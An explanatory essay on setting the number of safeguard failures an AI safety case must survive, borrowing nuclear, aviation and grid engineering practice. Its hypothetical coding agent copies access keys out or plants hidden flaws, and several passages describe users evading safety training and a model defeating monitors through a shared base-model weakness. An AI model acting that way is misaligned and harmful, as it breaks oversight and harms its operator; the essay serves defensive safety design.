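# How Many Safeguard Failures an AI Safety Case Should Be Built to Survive

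## Safeguards, safety cases and what a failure count measures

In AI safety, a safeguard is any measure meant to prevent a harmful outcome. Examples include training a model to refuse dangerous requests, a rule that bars it from deleting files, a second AI model that monitors it, and a person who approves risky steps. Developers of advanced AI systems usually combine several safeguards. A system's failure count is the number of safeguards that can fail at the same moment before serious harm becomes possible, and engineers have a method for working it out. The developer chooses how high that count should be and must be able to defend the choice.

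### Why developers stack safeguards

Every known safeguard fails some of the time. Safety training makes a model refuse most harmful requests, but users keep getting around it by rephrasing requests or splitting a harmful task into parts that look harmless. Filters on a model's inputs and outputs catch a lot, but determined people get past them too. Human reviewers are slow and tend to trust a machine's output too much. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, developers are responding with defence-in-depth, which means spreading safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of any one does limited damage.

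People usually picture layered safeguards as a row of slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice is a safeguard, each hole is a kind of case that the safeguard misses, and harm gets through only where the holes in every slice line up. The picture explains why a second imperfect layer helps. It is less useful for estimating how much, because that depends on whether the holes fall in the same places, which can't be worked out from the number of slices.

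Two quantities make the point exact. The miss rate of a safeguard is the share of harmful cases that it fails to stop. The joint miss rate of a stack is the share that every safeguard in the stack misses. For two safeguards,

joint miss rate = (miss rate of the first) × (share of the first one's misses that the second also misses).

Suppose two safeguards each miss 10 percent of harmful cases. If the second also misses 10 percent of the cases that the first misses, the joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that both miss, is 1 percent. If both miss the same cases, the joint rate is 10 percent and the second safeguard adds nothing. The joint rate can also be below 1 percent, if the second safeguard is especially good at catching the cases that the first misses. A developer who has measured the two miss rates only separately knows just that the joint rate is between zero and 10 percent.

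Some safeguards go by the name of AI control: measures meant to hold even if the model is working against them.

### What a safety case has to establish

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a particular system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The nuclear power and aviation industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to the most capable general-purpose models and divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments explain why the system meets them, starting from the presumption that it is unsafe until someone shows otherwise. The evidence includes test results and reports from outside experts who tried to make the system misbehave. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case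 holds, such as who has access to the model and which safeguards are running.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case whose objective is to keep the chance of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The case rests on an inability argument, which holds that the model lacks the skill to cause such a catastrophe even if it tries. While an argument like that holds, the failure count hardly matters, because the catastrophe would not follow even if every safeguard failed. The count starts to matter with more capable models, for which the developer has to argue either that the model will not use its abilities to do great harm or that the safeguards around it are effective. A developer who makes the second argument eventually has to account for safeguards that fail.

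Buhl and colleagues also distinguish a safety case from a developer's safety framework, the company-wide policy for all its most capable models. A safety case concerns one system in one setting, so a company could reasonably defend different failure counts for a public chatbot and for an agent with access to the company's servers.

On this account, a safety case must ultimately concern outcomes, so it is not enough that the design follows a standard or that the developer ran the right tests. This makes it difficult to show that a deployment is safe enough with a failure count alone, because "this stack survives any one failure" describes the design. A reviewer can accept that claim and still want to know why surviving one failure, rather than two, is sufficient.

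### Counting failures with cut sets

The method for finding the number comes from fault trees, which are diagrams that start from an unwanted event, the "top event", and work down through its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur for the event above them to happen, and an OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient on their own. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set out the technique for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A fault tree is useful because it gives a list of cut sets, which are sets of failures that together are enough to let the harm happen. A cut set is minimal if removing any failure from it would leave a set that is no longer enough.

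One of the handbook's examples has two pumps feeding water to a reactor through a single valve. The reactor loses its water if the valve fails closed, or if both pumps stop. Writing V for the valve failure and P₁ and P₂ for the pump failures, with a plus sign for "or" and a dot for "and":

no water = V + P₁·P₂

There are two minimal cut sets, {V} and {P₁, P₂}. The second pump is real redundancy, but a single stuck valve defeats it.

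The failure count N is the largest number such that harm is still prevented when any N safeguards fail together. It follows directly from the cut sets:

N = (size of the smallest minimal cut set) − 1

A group of failures smaller than the smallest cut set cannot contain a cut set, so the harm does not happen. A group the same size as the smallest cut set causes the harm if it is itself a cut set. The water system has a count of zero. Vesely and colleagues note that requiring that no single component failure cause the system to fail is the same as requiring that the system have no one-component minimal cut sets, which means a count of at least one.

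The failure count depends on how the safeguards are connected. For example, an AI assistant might draft and send email from a company's account, with a filter and a clerk each checking every draft and either able to stop it. A harmful message goes out only if the filter misses it (F) and the clerk approves it (H). The only minimal cut set is {F, H}, so the failure count is one.

Now suppose that the company wants to save the clerk's time. The clerk reads only the drafts that the filter flags and decides whether to release them. A harmful draft that the filter misses goes straight out. A harmful draft that the filter catches also goes out, if the clerk wrongly releases it. Each failure is enough without the other, so the minimal cut sets are {F} and {H} and the failure count is zero, although the company still has two safeguards and could truthfully say so. If each misses 10 percent of harmful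 drafts and their mistakes are unrelated, the first arrangement lets out 1 percent. The second lets out 10 percent past the filter plus a tenth of the remaining 90, which makes 19 percent, worse than either safeguard would do alone. (The joint miss rate is still 1 percent in both. It equals the share of harmful cases that get through only where every safeguard sees every case and any one of them can stop it.)

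In a failure count, "failure" can mean that a filter missed one message or that it crashed and stopped checking messages altogether. Cut sets treat these two failures the same way, even though the chance of harm can differ greatly between them.

Leaving out a cut set can also make the failure count too high, though never too low. Vesely and colleagues describe a tank filled by a motor-driven pump. A pressure switch stops the pump when the tank is full, and a timer stops it if the switch sticks. Both act through the same relay, so if the relay's contacts jam shut, the pump keeps running and the tank bursts. With the handbook's illustrative failure probabilities, the relay accounts for 86 percent of the calculated chance of a rupture, while each pair of failures involving the switch accounts for less than a tenth of a percent. Yet the most common mistake among students given this exercise was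 to go straight from the burst tank to the pressure switch and leave out the relay. Their failure count would still have been correct, at zero, because the tank wall can also fail by itself. If it couldn't, their count would have been too high.

### Components, layers and causes

The number of failures depends on what the analyst decides to count as one failure. Vesely and colleagues call this choosing a limit of resolution. An analyst studying a telephone might treat the whole instrument as a single part, or treat its transmitter and screws as separate parts. The right level depends on what the analysis is for.

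Suppose the email assistant gets a second filter and the clerk goes back to reading every draft, so that any of the three can stop a message. An analyst who counts components finds three, all of which must fail, so the failure count is two. An analyst who counts layers treats the two filters as one layer of automated screening and the clerk as a second layer, so the count is one. But suppose the filters and the clerk all work from a copy of each draft made by the same program, which sometimes drops attachments. A harmful attachment can then go out without any of them checking it. An analyst who counts causes finds that this one fault is enough to get past all three safeguards, so the failure count is zero.

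| What the analyst counts | Smallest set that lets harm through | Failure count |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Filter 1, filter 2, clerk | 2 |
| Layers | Automated screening, human reading | 1 |
| Causes | A fault in the shared extraction program | 0 |

All three counts correctly describe the same system, so readers learn little when a developer reports "two" without saying what was counted.

A common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards from one shared cause. The handbook's examples are an operator who miscalibrates every sensor in a plant and a broken steam line that knocks out all the instruments in a control panel. A shared cause defeats the system by itself only if it triggers every failure in some minimal cut set. For example, a bug shared by two filters doesn't defeat the system as long as the clerk can still see the attachment. The analyst therefore still starts with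 the cut sets and looks for what the members of each one have in common, such as a manufacturer, a location or a maintenance crew.

The arithmetic for independent failures makes it easy to underestimate how much this matters. If each component fails with a probability of one in a thousand, a cut set of one fails with a probability of one in a thousand, a cut set of two one in a million, and a cut set of three one in a billion. Vesely and colleagues use this as a rough guide to which cut sets deserve attention first, but they warn that assuming independence is optimistic. For a system with no single-component cut sets, they write, the calculated failure probability may be very far below the true one, and where dependencies are significant it is useful for comparing designs but not for stating an absolute risk. This is a problem for failure counts because the systems with no single-component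 cut sets are exactly those with a count of one or more.

### A coding agent with five safeguards

A hypothetical example will help compare the different ways of setting the number. A company uses an AI agent to write and run code on its internal systems. The company wants to prevent the agent from taking seriously damaging actions, such as copying access keys to an outside server or planting a hidden flaw in the company's product, and has five safeguards against them.

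| Safeguard | What it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A | The model's own trained behaviour | Leads the agent to refuse or avoid harmful actions |
| B | A rule layer, which is ordinary software | Flags any action that matches a written rule |
| C | An AI monitor on the same base model as the agent | Reads the agent's actions and flags harmful ones |
| D | A second AI monitor, also on that base model | Reads the agent's actions and flags harmful ones |
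| E | A human reviewer | Must approve anything that B, C or D flags |

An AI monitor is an AI model that reads another model's actions or outputs and flags or blocks harmful ones. A base model is the general model that a developer trains first and then adapts to particular jobs. Here, the agent and both monitors share a base model. If B, C or D flags an action, it waits for E's decision. Otherwise, it runs without a person seeing it.

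### The design basis and four ways to set the number

A design basis is the set of events and failures that a system must be shown to withstand. For a nuclear plant, it includes, for example, the largest earthquake or flood that the safety systems must withstand. It can also specify which protections the analyst must assume have failed. For the standard design-basis fire, the analyst assumes that automatic and manual firefighting both fail, except for equipment specifically designed to stay available. Events outside the design basis can still happen. At Fukushima in 2011, the plant withstood the earthquake, but a tsunami larger than the one in its design basis then came over the seawall. A required failure count is the part of a design basis that sets how many safeguards the developer must assume have failed, but it doesn't specify what the remaining ones must withstand.

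There are four positions on how many safeguard failures a safety case should be built to survive, or whether to set a number at all. The fixed-rule position is that a stack of safeguards should survive any single failure, however unlikely, as the nuclear single-failure criterion requires of a reactor's safety functions. The risk-target position is to start from a tolerable probability of harm and work back to the number of safeguards needed to achieve it. The whole-argument position is that reviewers should judge the safety case on its merits, without a set number, and treat the failure count as at most one piece of evidence. The shared-cause position is to set a number but count causes of failure instead of safeguards, because a model working against its overseers could defeat several safeguards through one weakness they share.

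## The case for a fixed rule: survive any single failure

The fixed-rule position takes its number, one failure, from nuclear engineering. For about half a century, reactor designers have worked to the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety function, such as cooling the fuel, to keep working when any one component fails. The criterion is part of design-basis analysis, in which the designer assumes that an accident has already begun and then adds the component failure. An AI developer who borrowed only the phrase "survive any single failure" could easily end up with a weaker rule than reactors must meet.

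### How engineers build a design basis

Inspectors at the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation use its *Design Basis Analysis* (2022) to judge this part of a safety case. The method is deterministic, meaning the analyst assumes particular things go wrong and checks that the plant stays safe, without calculating how likely harm is.

The plant's operator first lists the initiating faults, the events that could start an accident, such as burst pipes, fires, earthquakes and workers' mistakes. The list has to cover normal running and also shutdowns and maintenance, when workers open barriers on purpose and bring in new hazards. It also has to include the loss of shared services such as electricity or compressed air, which can set off faults in several parts of a site at once.

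The operator then sorts the faults by how often they are likely to happen.

| Frequency of the initiating fault | What the operator has to show |
|---|---|
| More than once in 1,000 years ("frequent") | A highly reliable means of protection that tolerates a single failure, plus a second, independent means that works in a different way |
| Between once in 1,000 and once in 100,000 years ("infrequent") | A highly reliable means of protection that tolerates a single failure |
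| Less than about once in 100,000 years | Outside the design basis, but still subject to other kinds of analysis |

Natural hazards have a separate cut-off of once in 10,000 years, because the records are too short to estimate how often rarer ones occur. The operator can also leave out faults that would have only minor consequences even with no protection.

The extra requirement for frequent faults comes from a multiplication. However good a safety system is, ONR does not accept a claim that a common cause will disable it less than once in every 100,000 demands. If a fault happens once a century and one such system protects against it, the fault and the loss of the system will coincide about once in ten million years:

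10⁻² per year × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷ per year

That is roughly where ONR stops expecting design-basis treatment. But ONR regards even one failure in 10,000 demands as a challenging claim, and at that rate the combination would occur once in a million years. So the designer has to assume that the whole system fails and show that something else takes over. Operators usually apply this as a rule to all frequent faults instead of repeating the calculation for each one.

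Next, the analyst uses conservative assumptions to work out what happens after each fault. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a British industry guide, defines conservatism as "being on the safe side", for example by estimating a radiation dose as higher than is likely. The analyst starts the plant in the least favourable state that its operating rules allow. The analysis does not count on ordinary equipment to help, or on operators to act until some time has passed, commonly 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere. The analyst also looks for cliff edges, where a small change, such as a pump delivering slightly less water than specified, would make the outcome far worse.

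In the last step, the analyst adds the worst single failure by finding the component whose loss would do the most damage and assuming that it fails, however unlikely that is. Each calculation needs only one such failure, but the same fault may need several calculations, because the failure that most weakens the shutdown system may not be the one that most weakens the containment building. Some operators save work by assuming several failures together, for instance that the most effective control rod stays out and that cooling relies on a single train, which is a set of pumps, pipes and power supplies that works as a unit. If the plant is safe with all of these failures, it is safe with any one of them.

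### What counts as one failure

Appendix A to Part 50 of the US federal nuclear regulations defines a single failure as an "occurrence" that leaves a component unable to perform its safety function, and it counts several failures that result from one occurrence as one. This definition is from the copy that CustomsMobile, a website that republishes regulations, checked in August 2026. So if a burst steam pipe soaks three pump motors, the plant has to survive the loss of all three. The appendix also applies the idea to particular systems, including on-site power. Criterion 17, reproduced in What is Nuclear's *10 CFR 50 App A*, requires a plant's on-site power supplies, including the batteries, to do their job "assuming a single failure".

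On paper, the nuclear rule already covers much of what supporters of the shared-cause position want. But an analyst has to think of a shared occurrence before counting it. *Item C-13* in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) list of generic safety issues concerns multiple failures that analysts cannot predict using the rule. They include identical components failing in identical conditions, control and protection systems that share a sensor, and one failure setting off the next. The NRC eventually dealt with them under six separate issues.

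Engineers also distinguish active components, such as pumps and valves, which have to start or move when needed, from passive ones, such as pipes, which mostly just have to stay intact. Under the US definition, a fluid or electrical system passes if it survives the failure of any one active component, assuming the passive ones work, and the failure of any one passive component, assuming the active ones work. The appendix dates from 1971, and a footnote still describes the conditions for considering passive failures in fluid systems as "under development". ONR expects operators to consider both kinds of failure. It accepts that a sound pipe is less likely than a valve to fail just when the plant needs it, but warns that the pipe may have degraded or that workers may have left it blocked after maintenance.

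Maintenance makes the rule stricter. ONR expects the analyst to assume that the worst combination of equipment the operating rules allow is out of service, and then to add the single failure. If one pump is enough to cool a reactor, two pumps will survive a single failure, but the plant needs a third if one may be out for maintenance. The EPR, a large European reactor design, has four trains of emergency cooling for this reason. After a pipe break, the designers assume that one train's water escapes through the break, a second train fails and a third is out for maintenance, which leaves one to cool the reactor. ONR makes an exception for urgent repairs that last hours or days, for which the operator can argue that the risk is small. American operators may run a plant with a train out of service for a limited time without assuming another failure.

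Under the maintenance rule, an AI company that updates its monitors every week would need a stack that holds with one safeguard offline and another failed. This would raise the required failure count from one to at least two.

### Fixed rules in aviation, spaceflight and power grids

Other safety-critical industries have similar rules, and they too have had to add something to the bare requirement.

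US rules for large aeroplanes require the manufacturer to show that any catastrophic outcome (usually the loss of the aircraft and many of the people on board) is extremely improbable and, separately, that no single failure can cause one. The manufacturer therefore cannot defend a single point of failure by calculating that the part will almost never break. In 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration added requirements for latent failures, which stay unnoticed until someone tests or needs the part. The rulemaking text on govinfo uses the abbreviation CSL+1, for "Catastrophic Single Latent Failure Plus One", for the case where an undetected failure leaves the aircraft one more failure away from catastrophe. Where two failures would together be catastrophic and either could stay latent for more than one flight, the manufacturer has to show that further protection is impractical, that catastrophe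 remains a remote possibility once the latent failure is present, and that the chance of the latent failure is no more than one in a thousand.

Nuclear engineers handle hidden failures more bluntly. A standard from IEEE (2014), the electrical engineers' professional body, covers single-failure analysis of safety-related power and control systems and gives examples of undetectable failures in an annex. The analyst assumes that all identified undetectable failures are present at once, then adds the single failure.

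NASA used to require crewed spacecraft to survive any two failures without killing or permanently disabling anyone on board. Since 2008 it has set a fixed minimum of one failure and used a safety analysis of each spacecraft to decide whether it must survive more. NASA has also long accepted that some parts, such as the main structure and pressure vessels, cannot have a spare, and it relies on wide design margins for those.

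Grid operators follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N lines, transformers and generators in use to stay within its limits after losing any one of them. The European Union's 2017 rules require operators to plan for every "ordinary" loss of one element. They must also plan for some "exceptional" losses, in which several elements fail from a common cause, and an agreed method determines which ones. After each loss, operators have a limited time, usually 30 minutes in North America, to rearrange the flow of power so that the grid could survive another. A comparable rule for AI would need to specify what happens after the first failure, for example that an agent stops work until its broken monitor is running again.

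### Why a fixed rule could suit AI

The main attraction of a fixed rule is that the developer doesn't have to estimate how likely each safeguard is to fail. Such estimates are hard to defend for AI. A filter's miss rate on one set of harmful requests holds only for similar requests, and people trying to get past the filter change their approach when the old one stops working. Under a fixed rule, the developer assumes that the filter has failed.

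A rule like this would still require some use of probabilities, because a nuclear operator needs frequencies to decide which faults belong in the design basis. For many AI systems, that decision is easy. A public chatbot receives harmful requests every day, far more often than ONR's threshold for a frequent fault, which is once in 1,000 years. A developer who followed British practice would therefore need two means of protection that work in different ways. The second would have to cope after the first had failed completely, which is a stricter requirement than tolerating the failure of a single component.

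A second advantage is that outsiders can check compliance. A tester switches off one safeguard, makes a set of harmful attempts and sees whether the others stop them, then repeats this for each safeguard in turn. A stack of n safeguards needs n such tests, whereas a rule that it must survive any two failures needs n(n − 1)/2. With twenty safeguards, that is 20 tests compared with 190. The tests also measure how often the remaining safeguards all miss the same attempt, so nobody has to assume that they fail independently. The model's own training can't be switched off, but testers can simulate its failure by having a model attempt harmful actions deliberately.

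The test is less clear-cut for AI safeguards than for reactor pumps. A pump of the right size either keeps the reactor cool or doesn't. With the monitor switched off, a filter and a reviewer together might stop 97 percent of harmful attempts, and someone has to decide whether that counts as surviving. If the pass mark is 99 percent, the developer has to justify that figure. This is probably the weakest point in the claim that a fixed rule needs no probabilities. The rule avoids guesses about how often safeguards break down, but someone must still set a tolerable miss rate for the ones that remain.

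A company that wants to launch a product also has every reason to believe its own low estimates of risk. The rule limits how much it can rely on them, because it must assume that a failure happens. Nuclear operators can still exclude some failures. They can leave out the bursting of the reactor pressure vessel, because there is no practicable protection against it, if they make a special and demanding argument that it will not happen. ONR also lets them argue that a particular failure is too improbable to consider. An AI developer would want similar exemptions, perhaps for the server that runs the agent and all its monitors. Exemptions do less damage when they are few and the safety case lists each one, since a reviewer can then see which failures the claim doesn't cover.

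American regulators are moving away from the rule, which may be the best evidence against copying it. Part 53, a new and optional set of licensing rules for reactors, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* (2026). Applicants must carry out a probabilistic risk assessment, another systematic evaluation of risk, or a combination of the two. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes a New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes this as a departure from standard design rules such as single-failure assumptions, as does American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*. Under the July 2026 text in the eCFR's *Design and Analysis Requirements*, applicants must still analyse design-basis accidents conservatively and take credit only for equipment they have classed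 as safety-related, but the requirements for that analysis do not include an assumed single failure.

The NRC went further on 1 July 2026, when it proposed a package of 17 measures, by Power Magazine's count. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposes letting applicants depart from the design criteria in Appendix A without an exemption. Chairman Ho Nieh said in the NRC's announcement that the package "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". *Some Observations On Risk-Informing Appendices A and B* (Sorensen, 2002) had already laid out options for bringing the same criteria into line with risk-based regulation.

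I don't think this settles much for AI.

The NRC can loosen the rule because it has decades of operating experience and failure data for pumps, valves and pipes, while AI developers have nothing comparable for monitors and filters. Speed and cost are also reasons for the change. A presidential order of May 2025 told the NRC to rewrite its regulations, and the agency expects the July package to save it and the industry $1.86 billion. Perkins Coie points out that the first applicants under Part 53 will have to prove their designs safe through their own analyses, with no precedents to follow. AI developers are already in that position, and a fixed rule would at least give them and their reviewers a starting point. ONR keeps both methods and does not let an operator disregard the deterministic rules just because it has met a probabilistic target.

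### Three Mile Island and accidents beyond the design basis

On 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Backup pumps started, but for eight minutes no water got through because two valves that should have been open were closed, probably since a test two days earlier. Pressure in the reactor rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. Emergency pumps came on automatically to replace the water, but the operators turned them down because the system appeared too full on their instruments. About half the core melted.

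The accident is weaker evidence against the single-failure criterion than the number of failures suggests. The loss of the feedwater pumps was the initiating fault, and after it came the closed valves, the stuck valve, the misleading light and the operators' mistake. But the presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the closed valves made little difference to the outcome beyond adding to the confusion, and that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps running. The equipment could cope with the initiating fault and a stuck valve, which is what the criterion is supposed to ensure.

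The operators' mistake was also partly a result of the stuck valve. Water was escaping from the top of the pressuriser, the tank whose level the operators used to judge how full the system was, so the level rose while the reactor was losing water. If several failures from one occurrence count as one, the stuck valve and the response to it were arguably a single failure that the plant did not survive. On that reading, the problem was less the number of failures the plant was designed to survive than the analysis, which had covered only hardware. There had been a warning eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a relief valve stuck open and the operators also cut back the emergency water, though that reactor was at low power and came to no harm. ONR now describes defence in depth as covering people and organisations too, so that no single technical failure, human-induced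 event or organisational shortcoming should be able to lead to harm.

The NRC responded by requiring better valve indicators and operator training, and regulators did not raise the number of failures a plant must survive from one to two. Over the following decades, they added requirements for accidents beyond the design basis, which the International Atomic Energy Agency and European regulators call design extension conditions. ONR explains that these accidents are more severe than those in the design basis or involve additional failures. An example is a frequent fault combined with a common-cause failure of every train of the system meant to deal with it. One group covers accidents that stop short of serious fuel damage, and another covers those in which the core melts.

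Analysts can make more lenient assumptions about these accidents. They can use realistic estimates instead of pessimistic ones, and they usually don't have to assume another single failure, since several things must already have gone wrong. Designers of new nuclear plants have to plan for such conditions from the start, while operators of existing plants look for improvements that are reasonably practicable. In the United States, the NRC added a section on mitigating beyond-design-basis events to Part 50 of its regulations after Fukushima. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Moves to Again Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* (2026) reports that the agency was still relying on that section in April 2026, when it moved to end a separate requirement to assess aircraft impacts.

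An AI developer could copy this arrangement. It would first show, on pessimistic assumptions, that its safeguards survive any single failure. It would then list the worst plausible combinations of failures, such as both monitors missing an attack while the reviewer has too many alerts to read, and show on realistic assumptions that the damage would be limited. This would address the objection that real accidents involve several failures, although nobody could prove that the list of combinations was complete.

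### What one failure would mean for a trained model

Engineers can put a wall between two pumps and give them separate power supplies, so it is fairly clear where one pump's failure ends. A trained model has no such internal boundaries. Its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights working together, and nobody can point to the part that refuses dangerous requests as an engineer can point to a valve. ONR warns that analysing failures component by component may not suit software, because its internal failures are too complex. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for ONR by the safety consultancy Adelard, adds that AI systems generally lack a specification of what they should do and reach their decisions in ways that are hard to inspect. It recommends analysing the whole system around the AI before the AI itself. For a fixed rule, this means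 drawing the boundary of a single failure around the whole model.

The smallest unit of failure is one wrong answer, such as a monitor approving one harmful action. That is too small for a safety case, because a phrasing that gets past a monitor once will probably do so again, and people share the ones that work. A more cautious unit is the whole model. The analyst assumes that the monitor gives the least helpful output it can for as long as the attempt lasts. The monitor might flag everything rather than stay silent, which could give the human reviewer so many alerts that they start approving flagged actions out of habit. Under the US definition, the monitor's failure and the reviewer's would then count as one.

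The unit could be larger still. In the coding-agent example, the agent and both AI monitors share a base model. If a flaw in that model leads the agent to attempt something harmful and both monitors to miss it, the flaw arguably counts as a single failure. The company would then have to show that the rule layer and the reviewer would be enough without the other three safeguards.

Passive safeguards are easier to fit into the rule. An agent on a machine with no outside connection cannot copy access keys to an outside server, whatever has gone wrong with its training. ONR lets nuclear operators count features like thick concrete walls as safeguards if the fault would not affect those features. The warning about pipes applies here too, since an engineer may have opened a connection for maintenance and forgotten to close it.

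The company also has to decide whether the agent's own good behaviour counts as a safeguard. If it does, harm requires at least two failures, because the agent must attempt a damaging action (A) and the reviewer must wrongly approve it (E). The failure count is one, so the company can truthfully claim to survive any single failure. But in a nuclear-style analysis, the analyst treats the damaging attempt as the initiating fault and adds a single failure to it. The reviewer's mistake is then enough to cause harm, so the same system fails the test. To pass, the company could require a second, independent approval or stop the reviewer from overriding the rule layer.

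## The case for deriving the number from a risk target

A fixed rule requires a chatbot that receives ten dangerous requests a year to survive as many safeguard failures as one that receives ten million. Supporters of a risk target think the number should depend on the danger. They would have the developer decide how often it could tolerate serious harm, estimate how often something will challenge the safeguards, and work out from these how many safeguards it needs.

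### From a tolerable frequency to a number of layers

Suppose a company could tolerate one seriously harmful action by its AI agents per century, or 0.01 a year, and expects 10,000 dangerous attempts a year. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the highest joint miss rate it can accept:

0.01 ÷ 10,000 = 0.000001, or one in a million

If each layer of safeguards misses a share p of the attempts, and the layers miss independently of one another, then all n layers miss a share pⁿ. The company needs the smallest n that brings pⁿ down to the target:

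n = ln(target) / ln(p), rounded up

With p = 0.1, meeting the risk target takes six layers. If any one layer can stop an attempt, harm requires all six to fail, so the safety case can survive five failures.

A rough estimate of the number of attempts is good enough for this calculation, because if the true number is ten times higher, the company needs only one more layer. It would need three layers at ten attempts a year and nine at ten million. Mistakes about the miss rate have a larger effect. If each layer misses 20 percent of attempts instead of 10, the company needs nine layers, and if each misses half, it needs twenty.

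The company could also improve the layers it has. Three layers that each miss 1 percent do as well as six that each miss 10 percent. A failure count doesn't reflect this, since the number of failures the system could survive would fall from five to two.

### Layers that fail together

Safeguards of the same kind tend to miss some of the same cases, and engineers often allow for this with the beta-factor model. It divides each layer's failures into two groups. A share β, the beta factor, comes from causes that make every other layer fail too, and the rest are the layer's own. For n similar layers:

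joint miss rate ≈ ((1 − β)p)ⁿ + βp

The first term is the chance that all the layers miss for separate reasons. The second is the chance that a shared cause makes them all miss at once. Adding layers shrinks only the first term.

| Layers, each missing 10 percent | Joint miss rate if independent | Joint miss rate if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
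| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.0100 |

However many layers the company adds, the joint miss rate never falls below 0.01. With 10,000 attempts a year, its six layers would let through about 100 harmful actions a year, but its target was one a century. The effective number of layers, or the number of independent layers that would do equally well, is two.

To reach one in a million with layers like these, the company would need a beta factor of no more than one in 100,000, far smaller than engineers usually measure for redundant equipment. After the second or third similar layer, it would gain more from making the layers less alike than from adding another. Halving the beta factor halves the floor on the combined failure probability, while extra layers can't lower that floor. ONR's limit on common-cause claims, one failure in 100,000 demands, is a similar floor.

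The beta-factor model is crude because it assumes that a cause of failure defeats either one layer or all of them. A real cause might defeat two AI monitors and leave a human reviewer unaffected. Even so, a developer can use the model to show that no number of similar layers will meet the target. A developer who only counted failures would score the same stack as five.

### Numerical targets in nuclear regulation

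Someone still has to choose the tolerable frequency. Many nuclear regulators have set one and use it alongside design rules such as the single-failure criterion. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) summarises a survey of more than twenty regulators and technical organisations. The usual measure is core damage frequency, the probability per reactor-year of an accident that damages the reactor core.

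A common benchmark is one in 100,000, but the figures vary. The United States and Japan have an objective of one in 10,000, while the Netherlands has a limit of one in a million. Switzerland gives existing plants a limit of one in 10,000 and an objective of one in 100,000. The regulators in Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no number.

The American figure stands in for the goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's existing risk of dying in an accident. The NRC generally translates this goal into a limit on the risk of prompt death of five in ten million per year for a person within a mile of the site. Analysts mostly work with core damage frequency instead because it is easier to calculate.

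The Dutch rule also accounts for the size of the accident. For accidents that kill n people, where n is more than ten, the limit is 10⁻³/n² per year. That allows an accident with 100 deaths once in ten million years and one with 1,000 deaths once in a billion. The AI safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched has a ceiling of one in ten million per year for 1,000 or more deaths, which would be about a hundred times too lenient by this standard.

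These differences are partly political. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that tolerable risk depends on who bears the risk and who benefits, and that people tolerate deaths from cars more readily than deaths from planes or trains. An AI company can do the arithmetic by itself, but it has no special authority to decide how much risk the public should accept.

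Some countries also set targets for individual safety systems. In Canada, each safety system's failure rate from all causes must be below one in 1,000 demands, and the rate at which the reactor fails to shut down must be below one in 100,000 demands. Two independent systems that each just met the first limit would fail together once in a million demands. The shutdown limit is ten times looser, which leaves some room for failures that share a cause.

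### The NRC's search for a risk-based single-failure rule

A plant can satisfy the single-failure criterion and still miss its core damage target, or meet the target without satisfying the criterion. In 2003 the NRC's commissioners asked for work on versions of the criterion that account for risk. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2005) reviewed the staff's work in *Draft Commission Paper on "Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion"*.

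The staff had used risk models of American plants to estimate how strongly redundancy in different systems affected core damage frequency, and found that the effect varied by a factor of about 100. This is probably the best evidence for the risk-target position, since the same rule improved safety a lot in some systems and hardly at all in others. The committee also noted that the NRC had needed separate rules for some of the failures that redundancy alone doesn't prevent.

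Besides continuing case by case, the staff offered three alternatives. The first used the frequency of whole accident sequences to decide which failures an analyst must assume. A plant could drop an assumed failure from its analysis if the sequence was rare enough and all the dropped sequences together were rare too. The second relaxed the redundancy requirements for equipment that matters little to safety. Under the third, which came closest to the layer arithmetic, each plant would choose a reliability target for every safety function, with more redundancy and diversity against frequent events and less against rare ones. The plant would then show that the targets together met the limits on core damage and large releases.

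Nobody had worked out what would count as breaking a rule of the third kind. An inspector can see that a second pump is missing, but it is much harder to tell whether a pump that has failed once in fifty starts violates a target of one failure in 1,000. An AI developer would have the same trouble judging a monitor that had just missed its first attack.

The staff and the committee agreed that it was too early to choose. The NRC released the staff's paper, *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Alternatives to the Single-Failure Criterion* (2005), that August, and a later NRC notice made the work part of the plan for what became Part 53. The NRC says it left the criterion out of Part 53 because the criterion deals with the loss of a component without explicitly considering how much that component matters to risk. Applicants under the new rules no longer have to meet the fixed number, but the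 Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* criticizes the rules for not defining a single, transparent standard for acceptable safety.

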